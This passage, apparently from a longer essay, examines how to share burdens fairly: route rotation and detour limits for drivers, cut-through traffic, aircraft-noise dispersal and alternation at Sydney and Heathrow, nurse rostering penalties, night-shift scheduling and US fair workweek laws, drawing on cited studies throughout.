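Unlike rotation among the three districts, rotation among drivers doesn't raise the total burden, because the wide road takes 60 minutes whoever drives on it. Rotation adds nothing to the total when people are interchangeable, and drivers making the same trip at the same time are roughly interchangeable.

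Hoffmann and colleagues prove that a schedule of this kind always exists for drivers with the same start and destination. The simplest version lists the drivers and moves everyone one place along the list each day, but with hundreds of drivers it takes hundreds of days to even out their travel times. Splitting the drivers into smaller groups can shorten this. Suppose the best plan sends 4 drivers on a 15-minute route, 6 on a 14-minute route and 8 on a 9-minute route, for an average of 12 minutes. Eight drivers can even out in two days by alternating between the 15-minute and 9-minute routes. The other ten can even out in five days if each takes the 14-minute route three times and the 9-minute route twice.

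In a simulation of Barcelona, half the schedules took 11 days or less, but 5% took more than 90 days and the longest took 777. A running-total rule, which gave the quickest routes each day to the drivers who were furthest behind, worked faster. After ten days, a measure of inequality based on squared differences had fallen to 7% of its starting value. The rule also works when different people drive each day.

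For 80% of trips in Barcelona, the slowest route in the best plan took less than a minute longer than the fastest, so alternating routes would make little difference to most drivers. The total saving was also small, at 1% to 4% in the five road networks tested. For about 17% of the start and destination pairs in Barcelona, average times were longer under the best plan than under the user equilibrium, and alternation could not fix this because it only equalises times among people making the same trip. The simulations also assumed that every driver would follow instructions.

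### Whether people learn to take turns

A driver whose turn it is to take the wide road could save about half an hour by using the short one anyway. *How individuals learn to take turns* (Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people resist this temptation without direction. Pairs of participants chose between a freeway and a side road at least 300 times. If both took the freeway, each scored 0. If they took different roads, the one on the freeway scored 300 and the other lost 100. If both took the side road, each lost 200.

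Taking turns on the freeway gives both players an average of 100 points. But if one player always takes the freeway while the other keeps alternating, the first averages 150 and the other loses an average of 50. Most pairs began with both players on the freeway. Eventually, 17 of the 24 pairs settled into lasting alternation, although this took more than 200 rounds in one typical case. Players could encourage alternation by returning to the freeway whenever their partner took an extra turn there. The main obstacle was people who rarely changed roads, because they didn't reciprocate when their partners offered to take the side road.

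Larger groups find it much harder to learn to alternate. Helbing and colleagues give a formula for how long a group must wait before the right switch happens by chance. If each person changes roads in 20% of rounds, two people wait about 50 rounds on average, four people about 1,700 and ten people about 40 million. But when two pairs who had already learned to alternate played together as a group of four, they quickly did so again.

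The stakes were low, since perfect alternation over 300 rounds earned only about 3 euros. The participants also knew they could average 100 points by varying their choices, a hint that real commuters don't get. So a few neighbours might learn to take turns, but thousands of commuters would need someone to coordinate them.

Software that chooses routes for people can do worse than the people themselves. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 50 AI agents choose repeatedly between two identical roads. Each road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone used it, so an even split took 60. Alternating between roads saves time only if drivers switch in opposite directions, but agents that knew only their own recent travel times nearly all switched together, almost every day, and averaged 96 minutes.

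In another version, the agents received a daily tip naming the less crowded road and a warning that others might follow the tip. About 96% of them then stayed on the crowded road, although any one of them could have saved more than an hour by switching. Groups of people with the same information stayed close to an even split. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. The overall average of about 71 minutes was much lower than the 95 minutes in groups made up only of agents, but it doesn't show how unevenly the burden fell. Two other families of AI models also shifted towards the crowded road, though less completely.

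Learning from experience doesn't necessarily help software take turns either. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *The Coordination Gap* that, in the simulated prize contest described earlier, a memory of earlier rounds brought groups of ten learning programs close to the turn-taking score of programs that moved at random, but left groups of five far below it.

### Limiting the detour

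Instead of rotating slow routes, a planner can limit how slow they may be. Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, first give each road a fixed length, such as its travel time under the user equilibrium. They then look for the lowest total travel time using only routes that are at most, say, 2% longer than the shortest. These are their results for Neukölln, a district of Berlin:

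| | Total travel time | Drivers over 10% slower than the fastest on the same trip | Drivers at least 10% slower than under the user equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 2,903 | 0% | 0% |
| Best plan with a 2% limit | 2,732 | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| System optimum | 2,653 | 15.3% | 4.6% |

The limit kept about two thirds of the time saved by the system optimum and greatly reduced the number of drivers with long detours. But the limit applied to the fixed lengths, not to actual travel times, which depend on where the traffic goes. Even under the 2% limit, the slowest 1% of drivers in Neukölln took at least 30% longer than the fastest on the same trip. In nearby Friedrichshain, they took at least 65% longer.

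Jalota and colleagues focus on actual travel times. In the user equilibrium, drivers count only their own time, while in the system optimum they also count all the delay they cause others. Under the proposed method, they count a fraction of that delay. In the two-road example, counting half of it puts 667 drivers on the short road, which then takes 40 minutes. The wide road takes 1.5 times as long as the short one, compared with twice as long in the system optimum, and the average time rises only from 45 minutes to 46.7. On real road networks, the method could halve the worst ratio between drivers' times while adding at most 2% to total travel time.

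Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026), in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, propose limiting the ratio of drivers' average travel time to the time on the fastest route, rather than the ratio for the slowest driver. They prove that the same numerical limit allows a total travel time at least as low, and often lower. With a limit of 1.5, the two-road example can keep its even split, since the average of 45 minutes is 1.5 times the fastest route's 30. The same limit on the slowest driver would require the 667 to 333 split.

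The average is a reasonable measure if drivers take turns, because each driver then gets the average over time. If the same 500 people take the wide road every day, the average hides their burden. A limit on detours makes the slow route more bearable, but it can also leave the same drivers on it. Limiting detours and taking turns work well together, and Hoffmann and colleagues point out that drivers can alternate within any plan, including one that limits detours.

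### Traffic through residential streets

Routes can burden residents as well as drivers. A navigation app that finds a less congested route may send thousands of drivers down a street built for a few dozen households. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists the effects on residents, including noise, pollution, damaged roads, danger outside schools and blocked access to hospitals.

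A plan that is better for drivers as a group can be worse for neighbourhood streets. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) describes a simulation of San Jose, California, in which these streets carried 4% of the distance driven when drivers chose their own quickest routes. They carried 5% under a plan that minimised total travel time and 11% under one that minimised fuel use. Under the fuel plan, delays on these streets rose from 62 hours to 900.

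*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. In the simulations, navigation apps lowered carbon dioxide emissions when traffic was light. In heavy traffic, the reduction shrank as more drivers used the apps, and emissions were sometimes higher than without them.

Spreading traffic over more streets isn't an obvious remedy. Suppose 100 cars an hour move from a main road that carries 1,000 to a side street that carries 10. Other things being equal, average noise falls by about half a decibel on the main road, which is too little to notice, and rises by about 10 decibels on the side street, which sounds roughly twice as loud. Noise alone therefore favours keeping traffic on the main road, but people who live there often have little choice about it and may already breathe the dirtiest air.

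*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes recommending routes so that they cover places more evenly. The routes it allows pass through 81% more places on average than the shortest routes, and are at most 11% longer. That could help shops that want passing customers, but it could just spread the nuisance for residents who want quiet.

Some towns have tried to keep the traffic out. In January 2018, Leonia, a small town in New Jersey near a busy bridge to New York, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour, with fines of $200. A state judge struck down the original rules later that year because the town lacked state approval. Other places have used speed bumps, one-way streets and bans on turning at busy times. The app company Waze said it would use any road legally open to through traffic and would update its maps when a town changed the rules.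 That gives towns some control, but a town that closes its streets may send the traffic to the next town.

### Precise navigation and aircraft noise

Aircraft noise raises the same choice between spreading a burden and concentrating it. Planes that steered by radio beacons on the ground typically spread out over a band up to several kilometres wide. Planes using satellite navigation can follow nearly the same line every time. This saves fuel and simplifies air traffic control, but almost all the flights then pass over the same people.

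The case for concentrating flights on one path is that fewer people hear the planes. Planners can also route that path over farmland, industry or water and restrict new housing beneath it. Suppose 200 flights a day pass over 5,000 people at an average noise level of 60 decibels. If the airport divides the flights evenly among four paths, each over a different 5,000 people, the level under each path falls by only 6 decibels, because the decibel scale is logarithmic. The noise then reaches 20,000 people at 54 decibels.

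The threshold determines whether official figures show this as an improvement. The number of people above 57 decibels falls from 5,000 to zero, but the number above 51 rises from 5,000 to 20,000. British policy long used 57 decibels as its main marker, and in 2017 it began to assess harm from 51. Counts of people above a threshold are only a crude guide to which arrangement does less harm, because that depends on how harm increases with noise.

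Concentration also makes it cheaper to protect homes. If insulating a home costs $20,000 and each path passes over 2,000 homes, insulating the homes under one path would cost $40 million, while insulating those under four would cost $160 million. But insulation doesn't help people who are in the garden or have their windows open, so it makes up for only part of the burden.

On 18 September 2014, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published new flight routes for the main airport in Phoenix, Arizona, and put them into effect the same day. According to *Case Law Details*, a summary of the dispute that followed, the FAA had consulted a "low-level" official in the city's aviation department but had not involved the public. After residents complained, the FAA met with the city and looked at alternatives but did not bring back the old routes.

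Phoenix and a historic neighbourhood association sued the FAA and won (Griffith, 2017). The court found that the FAA had denied the city its right to take part in the process and had broken environmental and transport law (Justia, *Phoenix v. Huerta*, 2017). It did not decide whether an agency may put most of the noise over one neighbourhood. In February 2018, the court narrowed its ruling to departure routes (D.C. Circuit, *City of Phoenix, Arizona v. Michael P. Huerta and Federal Aviation Administration*, 2018). The two sides described how they would carry out the ruling in the FAA's *Memorandum Regarding Implementation of Court Order* (2018), and that spring the FAA moved westbound departures back close to their old paths.

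### Sharing noise in Sydney and alternating it at Heathrow

Sydney chose to spread aircraft noise after a new parallel runway, opened in 1994, concentrated flights over the suburbs to the north and led to large protests. Under a plan adopted in 1997, air traffic controllers switch between combinations of runways during the day. The plan aims to send 17% of flights to the north, 13% to the east, 15% to the west and 55% to the south, mostly over water. The north has usually had more than its 17%, partly because the parallel runways handle the most traffic at busy times. As with power cuts, the burden is harder to share when the system has little spare capacity.

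London's Heathrow airport alternates landing noise between the areas under its two approach paths. When planes approach over London, which happens about 70% of the time, most land on one runway until 3 p.m. and on the other for the rest of the day. The order reverses each week. A household under one path therefore has quieter mornings one week and quieter afternoons and evenings the next, and can look up the schedule in advance.

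Average noise figures don't show the difference between this policy and dispersal. If the airport in the earlier example used each of its four paths every fourth day, the long-run average under each path would be 54 decibels, the same as with 50 flights every day. But residents would have three quiet days out of four instead of none.

Some evidence suggests that people value such breaks. In the late 2000s, the British government considered using both Heathrow runways for landings and take-offs all day, which would have allowed about 540,000 flights a year instead of 480,000. It dropped the idea in 2009 after many residents defended alternation in a public consultation. People who respond to consultations may care more about noise than their neighbours do, so this doesn't show how much a typical resident values the breaks.

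The breaks also have to be quiet enough. Listening tests for Heathrow in the 2010s suggested that people value a break only if the noise falls by around 9 decibels. Planes descend at about 3 degrees, so 10 kilometres from the runway they are about 520 metres up. When landings switch to the other runway, 1.4 kilometres to the side, the planes are nearly three times as far from someone who lives under the first path, which by a rough calculation makes them about 9 decibels quieter. At 20 kilometres, the planes are twice as high and the drop is only about 4 decibels. Alternation therefore helps most near the airport, where the noise is worst. Further out, the paths would have to be further apart to give the same relief.

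Moving flight paths has another drawback, because surveys often find that people react more strongly to new noise than to the same level of noise they already live with. A timetable people have known for years avoids much of this problem, but a new scheme to share noise can anger those who previously had little.

Official policy has moved away from a general preference for concentration. In 2013, British policy was still that using as few routes as possible was usually best. Under the government's 2017 guidance, planners were instead to reduce the total harm from noise and consider several routes with planned breaks from noise where local conditions suit them. In the United States, a 2018 law requires the FAA to consider spreading out new satellite-guided departure routes below 6,000 feet if the airport requests it after consulting residents. But the change must not significantly increase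 noise over other sensitive areas, which can rule out sharing the noise when the moved flights would have to pass over other people's homes.

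## Work shifts

A hospital ward needs nurses at night, at weekends and on public holidays, and rostering software chooses who works those shifts each time they come round. The software sorts the hospital's requirements into hard constraints, which every roster must meet, and soft constraints, which a roster may break at the cost of a penalty. It then looks for the roster with the lowest total penalty.

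Ceschia, Dang and colleagues (2015), in *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)*, set out a widely used test version of this problem. The hard constraints require a minimum number of nurses with the right skills on each shift and at most one shift per nurse per day. They also forbid certain sequences, such as an early shift the day after a late one. The soft constraints include these:

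| What the roster does | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Leaves a shift one nurse short of the ideal number | 30 |
| Takes a run of working days one day past its limit | 30 |
| Gives a nurse a shift they asked not to work | 10 |
| Gives a nurse one shift more than their contract allows over the whole period | 20 |
| Gives a nurse one weekend more than their contract allows over the whole period | 30 |

The penalties determine how the program trades one goal against another. To bring a shift up to its ideal staffing, the program will deny two nurses' requests, because the denials add 20 penalty points and reaching ideal staffing removes 30.

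The program adds up the penalties, so spreading extra weekends among nurses does not lower the total. Three extra weekends add 90 whether one nurse works all three or three nurses work one each. If the penalty grew with the square of each nurse's excess, the first arrangement would add 270 and the second would still add 90.

As with the three districts, a stable difference between people can concentrate the burden. In a nurse-scheduling test by Torres and colleagues, a roster scores higher when senior nurses work the evening shifts, which tend to be the hardest. Without a fairness term, the same senior nurses would get as many evenings as the rules allowed.

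### When the count goes back to zero

In the competition, a program plans one week at a time, for four or eight weeks, without seeing the weeks ahead. After each week it receives each nurse's last shift, current run of working days or days off, and total shifts and weekends so far. The judges check the totals only at the end. If a nurse may work two weekends in four weeks and the program assigns the first two, any later weekend will incur a penalty, even if the ward needs that nurse.

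When a new period begins, the program keeps the record of who has just finished a night shift but resets all the totals to zero. Someone who worked every permitted weekend in the last period therefore starts with the same total as someone who worked none. Resetting the totals makes sense in a competition, but in a hospital it can hide an inequality that lasts from one period to the next.

Suppose four nurses share four unpopular shifts each month, three Sundays and a public holiday. The software gives each nurse one of them. Bob, Carla and Dan ask for both Christmas Day and New Year's Day off. Ann lives alone and doesn't think she has a good enough reason to ask. Giving her the holiday adds no penalty to the schedule, while giving it to anyone else adds a penalty of 10.

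| | December | January | Unpopular shifts | Holidays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Christmas Day | New Year's Day | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | Sunday | Sunday | 2 | 0 |
| Carla | Sunday | Sunday | 2 | 0 |
| Dan | Sunday | Sunday | 2 | 0 |

Each month's roster looks equal, and so does the two-month total of unpopular shifts, so carrying that total forward would not help Ann. The software needs a separate running total for holidays. If a second holiday carried a penalty of 30, the software would refuse one of the other requests in January instead. But if the hospital reset the holiday count every 1 January, the reset would erase Ann's Christmas shift just before the software decided who works New Year's Day.

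Some hospital systems use longer records. *A Component Based Heuristic Search method with Adaptive Perturbations* (2008) describes rosters for wards of up to 30 nurses at a large UK hospital. To spread unpopular shifts and refused requests evenly, the program assigns each weekly shift pattern a penalty for each nurse, based partly on the patterns that nurse has recently worked.

The rules for counting shifts matter as much as how far back the software's records go. *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2025) counts a weekend as worked if a doctor has a duty on Saturday or Sunday, or one on Friday that ends after a set time, such as 9 p.m. A program that didn't count late Fridays could assign them all to one doctor and still show equal weekend totals.

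### What healthcare workers consider fair

Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, asked whether staff want equal shift counts. They interviewed three nurses at a retirement home and then surveyed 51 healthcare workers, nearly all in Germany. About half of the 51 mentioned equality when asked what fairness meant in general, and 71% did when asked about shift scheduling. (For the general question, the paper gives 59%, but its own counts come to 26 people, or 51%.)

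The answers changed when the researchers described specific conflicts. In each case, the participant and a colleague wanted the same day off, and only one could have it. Their arguments were based on need (such as a doctor's appointment), equality (few recent weekends off) or what they had done for the team (often standing in for sick colleagues). Participants rated the fairness of each decision from 1 to 7.

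| Argument | Average rating when it won | Average rating when it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 5.06 | 4.07 |
| Equality | 4.57 | 4.68 |
| Past contribution | 4.11 | 4.99 |

The equality argument is close to a running-total rule, and participants found it less fair than deciding by need. They still rated it above the middle of the scale, so the result is a reason to make exceptions to the rule rather than abandon it. One of the "past contribution" arguments was that someone had recently had exhausting shifts, which is also a claim about past burdens, so the low rating for that category combines judgments about contributions and burdens.

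Participants who read that the two colleagues had decided together gave an average of 4.84, compared with 4.33 among those who read that a computer had decided. This is weaker evidence than the ratings of the arguments because only 51 people were split between the two versions.

Deciding by need can also be unfair. One young nurse interviewed, who had no children, resented being told that she could easily work 12 or 13 days in a row. Staff may also have to reveal private matters to get a day off. Uhde and colleagues suggest that software should keep free weekends and granted requests roughly equal, point out conflicts early, and let staff settle them. If they can't agree, a coin toss avoids having to decide how much a request denied three months ago should count.

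### Permanent and rotating night work

People who work at night have to sleep when their body clock is set for being awake. Someone who always works nights might adapt, while someone who rotates has to keep adjusting. Rotation could therefore add to the total harm. Counting shifts would miss this because it treats every night shift as the same burden, whatever someone worked the week before.

Santonja, Dros and colleagues (2026), in *Shift work schedule patterns and sleep outcomes*, surveyed 6,245 workers in eight European countries:

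| | Permanent days | Permanent nights | Rotating shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic insomnia | 17.7% | 20.4% | 23.8% |
| Average sleep under 6 hours | 6.2% | 16.2% | 15.4% |

One study, which adjusted for age, income and other differences, found that the odds of chronic insomnia were 42% higher for rotating workers than for permanent day workers. The odds were 17% higher for permanent night workers, but that result was also consistent with no difference. Both groups had about three times the day workers' odds of short sleep.

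Suppose the percentages in the table were caused entirely by the schedules, and a workplace with 300 staff needed 100 of them at night. If everyone rotated, about 71 would have chronic insomnia and 46 would sleep too little. If the same 100 people always worked nights, the figures would be 56 and 29. Rotation would do more harm in total because people who work only some nights are about as likely to sleep too little as people who always work nights, but concentration would still leave 100 people with all the night work.

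People partly choose their shifts, so the schedules account for only part of the percentages. Nabe-Nielsen, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep duration and quality in permanent night work*, compared Danish warehouse workers on permanent nights with police officers on rotating shifts. Of the warehouse workers who answered the question, 85% said they often or always preferred night work, compared with 39% of the police officers. People who tolerate nights badly also tend to leave, so those who remain look healthier (*Sleep Quality in Shift-Working Nurses*). An employer who forced 100 people onto permanent nights could expect worse results than those in the table.

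Even these mostly willing night workers slept only 5 hours 39 minutes after a night shift, compared with 7 hours 24 minutes on recovery days. Men on permanent nights slept 8 minutes longer after a night shift than the police officers, a difference that could easily be chance. Most permanent night workers probably never adapt fully, because they return to a daytime schedule on their days off. The two groups did very different jobs, but the study gives little evidence that permanent nights protect sleep. *Exposome project for health and occupational research night shift cohort (EPHOR-NIGHT)* reports worse sleep quality among permanent night workers (9.5 on a scale where higher is worse) than among rotating workers (8.7) or day workers (8.2).

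Injuries are another reason to limit consecutive night shifts. Folkard and Tucker's 2003 review, *Shift work, safety and productivity*, put the risk of injury about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. Compared with the first night, the risk was 6% higher on the second consecutive night, 17% higher on the third and 36% higher on the fourth.

Studies of disease mostly compare shift workers with day workers. A 2012 review by Vyas and colleagues found a 23% higher risk of heart attack among shift workers. For diabetes, Gan and colleagues (2015) found 9% higher odds among shift workers overall and 42% higher odds among those on rotating shifts. These figures give reason for caution about rotation, but self-selection affects them too, and they don't show what would happen if the same people switched to permanent nights.

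### Speed and direction of rotation

The direction in which a roster rotates also affects sleep. A forward rotation goes from morning to evening to night shifts, and a backward rotation does the reverse. Most people find it easier to stay up later than to fall asleep earlier, so their body clock copes better with forward rotation. Forward rotation also leaves more time between shifts. If shifts change at 6 a.m., 2 p.m. and 10 p.m., a worker gets 24 hours off between a morning shift and the next day's evening shift, but only 8 between an evening shift and the next day's morning shift.

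*Effects of Clockwise and Counterclockwise Job Shift Work Rotation* found that nurses on a fast backward rotation slept less and had more trouble staying alert than nurses on a fast forward one. The short breaks between shifts in the backward rotation may explain part of the difference. A hard constraint like the competition's ban on an early shift after a late one would remove those short breaks whichever way the roster rotated.

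The evidence on rotation speed is less consistent. *Current sleep interventions for shift workers* favours fast rotation, such as two mornings, two evenings, two nights and two days off, over blocks of seven. Two nights are too few for the body clock to shift far, so people return to normal hours sooner. Nabe-Nielsen and colleagues found that sleep got about 13 minutes shorter with each additional night worked in a row, which also supports short runs. But a Korean study, *The relationship between quality of sleep and night shift rotation interval*, linked longer intervals between rotations to better sleep.

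In Santonja and colleagues' survey, insomnia was most common among people whose shifts changed daily, while short sleep was most common among those whose shifts changed every two or three weeks. The survey cites a 2023 Cochrane review of 11 studies, which rated the evidence for changing shift schedules as low or very low quality. The best-supported rota is probably one that rotates forward, with a few nights in a row and enough rest after each change. Changing people's shifts every day to equalize their totals could do more harm than the small inequalities it removes.

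### Unpredictable hours

Two workers can have the same number of late shifts, but one may know the dates two weeks ahead while the other learns them the night before. Short notice is an added burden for the second worker, and counting shifts doesn't capture it.

Frequent schedule changes are common in American shops and restaurants. According to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*, many employers use algorithms that often change schedules to match expected demand. A late change can move the cost of a quiet day from the shop to its staff, much as unpaid waiting puts the cost of low demand on platform drivers. The National Women's Law Center's *Schedules Can Work* (2026) reports that hourly workers say they would give up some of their earnings for a predictable income.

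Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe (2020), in *Losing sleep over work scheduling?*, surveyed about 16,000 hourly workers at large US chains. In the past month, 67% had a shift's timing changed and 45% had worked a "clopening", a closing shift followed by the next opening shift with less than 11 hours between them. Each experience was associated with sleep quality about 0.19 points lower on a four-point scale, compared with 0.10 points lower for a regular night shift. The night-shift figure probably understates the harm, because the comparison group included many people on variable schedules. The survey also can't establish cause.

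*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) provides stronger evidence, from a randomised experiment at 28 stores of the clothing chain Gap. For up to nine months, 19 stores tried a package of changes and 9 did not. The package included an app for swapping shifts, more regular start and finish times, and a loose guarantee of at least 20 hours a week for some part-time staff. All 28 stores already gave staff two weeks' notice of their shifts, so the experiment did not test the effect of advance notice.

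Schedules became only slightly more stable. In weeks with the package, 41% of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes off schedule, compared with 46% in other weeks. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report*, found that sleep quality improved by 6% to 8%, but found few other average effects on health. Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, report that sales rose by 3.3% and hours of labour fell by 1.8%, raising productivity by 5.1%.

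Changes in the number of customers explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in staff hours. Managers also blamed inaccurate information about deliveries, late changes to promotions and visits by executives. Much of the burden that unstable hours placed on staff therefore came from decisions that head office could have made earlier.

### Laws on notice and late changes

Ten US cities and states have passed "fair workweek" laws. These typically require large chains to give two weeks' notice of schedules, pay extra for late changes and offer new hours to existing part-time staff before hiring. In *Fair Workweek laws in the US*, Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026) surveyed more than 87,000 workers over seven years. They compared five places, before and after their laws took effect, with places that had no such law.

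| | Before the law | Change due to the law |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks' notice | 45% | +13 points |
| Clopening shifts | 45% | −8 points |
| Late changes to shift times | 65% | −7 points |
| Cancelled shifts | 15% | No clear change |
| On-call shifts | 24% | No clear change |

The result for late changes was weaker than the first two because it was not significant under some other ways of weighting the data. Schneider and colleagues found no sign that employers cut wages or benefits in response. Workers did not get more hours either, although that was one of the laws' aims.

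The share of workers with two weeks' notice of their schedules rose by 25 percentage points in New York City but only 5 in Philadelphia. New York has imposed the largest penalties, so enforcement may explain much of the gap. Workers often don't receive what these laws guarantee. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers’ and managers’ experiences with Fair Workweek laws* found that fewer than a third of covered workers whose managers had sent them home early reported getting the partial pay the law requires, about the same share as at workplaces without such a law.

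Laws that require advance notice of shifts don't necessarily make hours more regular, because an employer can comply by publishing an erratic schedule early. *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* used the records of seven retail chains in Los Angeles. After the city's two-week notice law took effect, the share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8%, but start times and weekly hours became no more consistent.

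The five laws did not measurably reduce on-call shifts, but Gap ended its own almost at once by changing its scheduling software so that managers could no longer enter them.
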